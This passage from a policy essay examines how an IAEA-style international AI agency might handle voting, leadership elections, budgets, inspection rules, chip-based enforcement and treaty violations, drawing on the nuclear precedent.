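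For broad policy, there is a stronger case for seeking consensus and voting only if that fails. WAICO has this rule, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested it for approving the UN panel's reports. The quorum and voting threshold still matter. With 37 members, WAICO would have a quorum at 25, and 17 of those could carry a decision. In November 2026, by Mills's count, the UN's economic committee passed a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, which is enough for a simple majority but twelve votes short of two-thirds.

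### Who picks the chief executive

Now the same Board has to elect a Director General under the IAEA's rules. The United States and China each back a candidate, and a third candidate comes from a state in neither camp.

| Candidate | First ballot | Later ballots | Governors who could accept the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-backed | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Chinese-backed | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Unaligned | 7 | Eliminated | 30 |

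The unaligned candidate comes last and drops out. The other two then face each other in three ballots, but neither gets the 24 votes needed to win. Both also fail in the yes-or-no votes that follow, the American-backed candidate with 20 votes for and 15 against, and the Chinese-backed one with 15 for and 20 against. The chair calls for new nominations, as happened at the IAEA in March 2009, and the agency has no permanent head.

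If each governor had voted for every candidate they found acceptable, the unaligned candidate would have won on the first day with 30 votes. This wouldn't always work, because governors might vote only for their favourite even when they found others acceptable. Still, an agency could copy the IAEA's two-thirds threshold without copying its order of voting.

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China jointly choose the Director General for a four-year term, renewable once. Either country could refuse a second term, but dismissal would require both to agree. This would probably protect the Director General better than the IAEA's system, where one who hopes for a third or fourth term has to worry that any twelve governors could block reappointment. But if the two countries couldn't agree on a candidate, the post would stay empty. A treaty could deal with that by naming a deputy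 who takes over automatically.

Rafael Grossi's campaign to become UN Secretary-General suggests that an AI agency should also require its head to step aside before running for another international post.

### Who pays

The Board's third vote is on the budget, which needs a two-thirds majority. The American side wants more inspectors. China and many of the seventeen want the agency to spend more on computing power and training for poorer countries.

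The American version fails with 20 votes for, 13 against and 2 abstentions. China's version also fails, 19 to 16, even if all seventeen support it. A package with something for each side passes, as the IAEA's did in 2003, but it costs more than either version. The seventeen benefit most from the rule because they can block any budget without help from the United States or China.

The IAEA's cash shortages show how risky it is to depend on a few large payers, since members may not pay on time even after a budget is approved. Under the IAEA's scale of assessments, the United States and China would together owe about 44 per cent of an AI agency's budget. Scher and colleagues would have council members pay for everything, which seems fair if only two states govern. But if the agency cost as much as the IAEA, €442 million a year, and the two split the bill equally, a late payment from either would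 leave it with enough money for only six months.

WAICO's members will pay according to classes based on those of the Universal Postal Union, and its council may also accept gifts from companies and individuals. Accepting such gifts would be a mistake for an agency that inspected AI companies, because the companies would be helping to pay their inspectors. An annual fee on each large computing cluster, along with a reserve equal to a full year's spending, might work better. This is conjecture, and a fee would give owners another reason to hide a cluster.

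### Who approves new inspection methods

The IAEA needs each state's consent for new inspection duties. This requirement respects treaties, but getting consent can take decades, and AI developers would have replaced their methods many times by then.

Scher and colleagues' draft lets the technical staff propose changes to important numerical limits, such as the size of a permitted training run. In an emergency, the Director-General could change some limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This is probably the draft's most useful idea for an agency that kept a Board, because it lets the staff act before governments agree while leaving the final decision to governments.

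Voting rules could matter more if an agency governed AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips with built-in rules that governments could update together. At the IAEA, a state can reject a new protocol and carry on under its old agreement. A state couldn't opt out of an update that took effect on every chip, and a majority might use one to slow down a rival's hardware. The paper therefore expects major states to insist on a veto, or on enough votes to block an update alone.

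If an update needs *k* of *n* votes, a state with *n* − *k* + 1 votes can block it. On a 35-vote Board where 24 must agree, a state would need 12 votes to do so. Giving the United States and China 12 each would let either block an update, but would leave only 11 for all the other states. Weighted votes with a larger total would be more reasonable, and the International Monetary Fund already works this way. Its most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States can block them because it holds slightly more than 15 per cent.

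### What happens to violators

If an AI agency reported violators to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does, the United States and China could veto action against themselves, and they are the states best able to break an AI agreement. Russia and China have already made the Board's report on Iran largely symbolic, even though they were protecting a partner rather than themselves.

The other difficulty is timing, because the IAEA Board took almost fifteen months to report Iran after finding it in breach, but Belfield notes that companies train their most capable systems in months. If an AI agency's board moved at that pace, a government that wanted to cheat could finish its model while the board was still negotiating a text.

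Belfield would make access to chips depend on compliance. Exporters could stop deliveries without a Security Council vote, and this would hurt most countries quickly. It would not hurt the United States, whose companies design the chips. Scher and colleagues go further by allowing members to disrupt a violator's AI development. Between nuclear powers, that could lead to war. Even without a war, the disruption could end inspections, as the attacks on Iran largely did.

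Losing a vote for unpaid dues is the only IAEA penalty that has worked without a political fight in recent years. An AI agency could extend this penalty, for instance to members that haven't filed their chip inventories within 120 days, the deadline in Scher and colleagues' draft. The IAEA's record is evidence that automatic penalties get applied, but it doesn't show that losing a vote would make a great power change its behaviour.

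### Where the nuclear comparison is weakest

Private companies own most of the leading AI models and the computers that train them. An AI agency could still follow the IAEA's model, since the IAEA already inspects private companies in Japan and Germany under safeguards agreements that make the governments answerable for what those companies do. But the negotiations over the Additional Protocol showed that governments fight hard for their companies.

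A second complaint is that too few states have anything to inspect. Whether that is true depends on how large a company or computing cluster must be before the rules apply. Belfield expects regulators to concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. If so, most of the 35 members of a Board would be judging a handful of others. Scher and colleagues would require states to declare any cluster larger than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000. Under that rule, universities in dozens of countries would have something to declare. The limit is this low because sixteen such chips could perform 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring begins, in about a week, and reach the prohibited 10²⁴ in nearly two years.

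An AI agency would also have weaker evidence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of material, while AI capabilities "have no equivalent". Belfield counters that training needs huge amounts of electricity and specialised equipment, which inspectors can monitor much as they monitor enrichment. He is right about training on today's scale, though he admits that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would undermine his argument. But inspectors who count chips can learn only how large a model someone could train, not what the finished model can do. The IAEA's Board split over Syria even with a finding of "very likely", and an AI agency's Director General would often have less evidence.

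*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists further criticisms, including the speed of AI development and the lack of shared alarm like that after Hiroshima. The point about alarm is overstated, because governments were alarmed in 1946 and still failed to agree on international control. The IAEA opened eleven years later with a much smaller job. An AI agency could also start small. Belfield would begin with national institutes jointly testing models and would inspect data centres only in the fifth phase.

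The IAEA's founders could also offer countries nuclear assistance in return for inspections. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls this combination of inspection and assistance a blueprint for AI. An AI agency could offer advanced chips in place of uranium, which may appeal to most countries. Models would be a weaker incentive, because anyone can download many good ones without promising anything in return. The IAEA's bargain also worked less well than its admirers suppose, since inspections became nearly universal only with the NPT.

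The hardest problem is that the NPT's bargain left out the strongest states, so the IAEA has never had to search the United States or Russia for a secret weapons programme. To be useful, an AI agency would have to start with the states that lead in AI. The better precedents for this in Scher and colleagues' draft are the treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles, with hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I alone. Those treaties had no Board, and each side judged for itself whether the other was complying. The United States and China could begin with a similar treaty and add a Board with elected members later, when other states had enough computing power to need inspecting.
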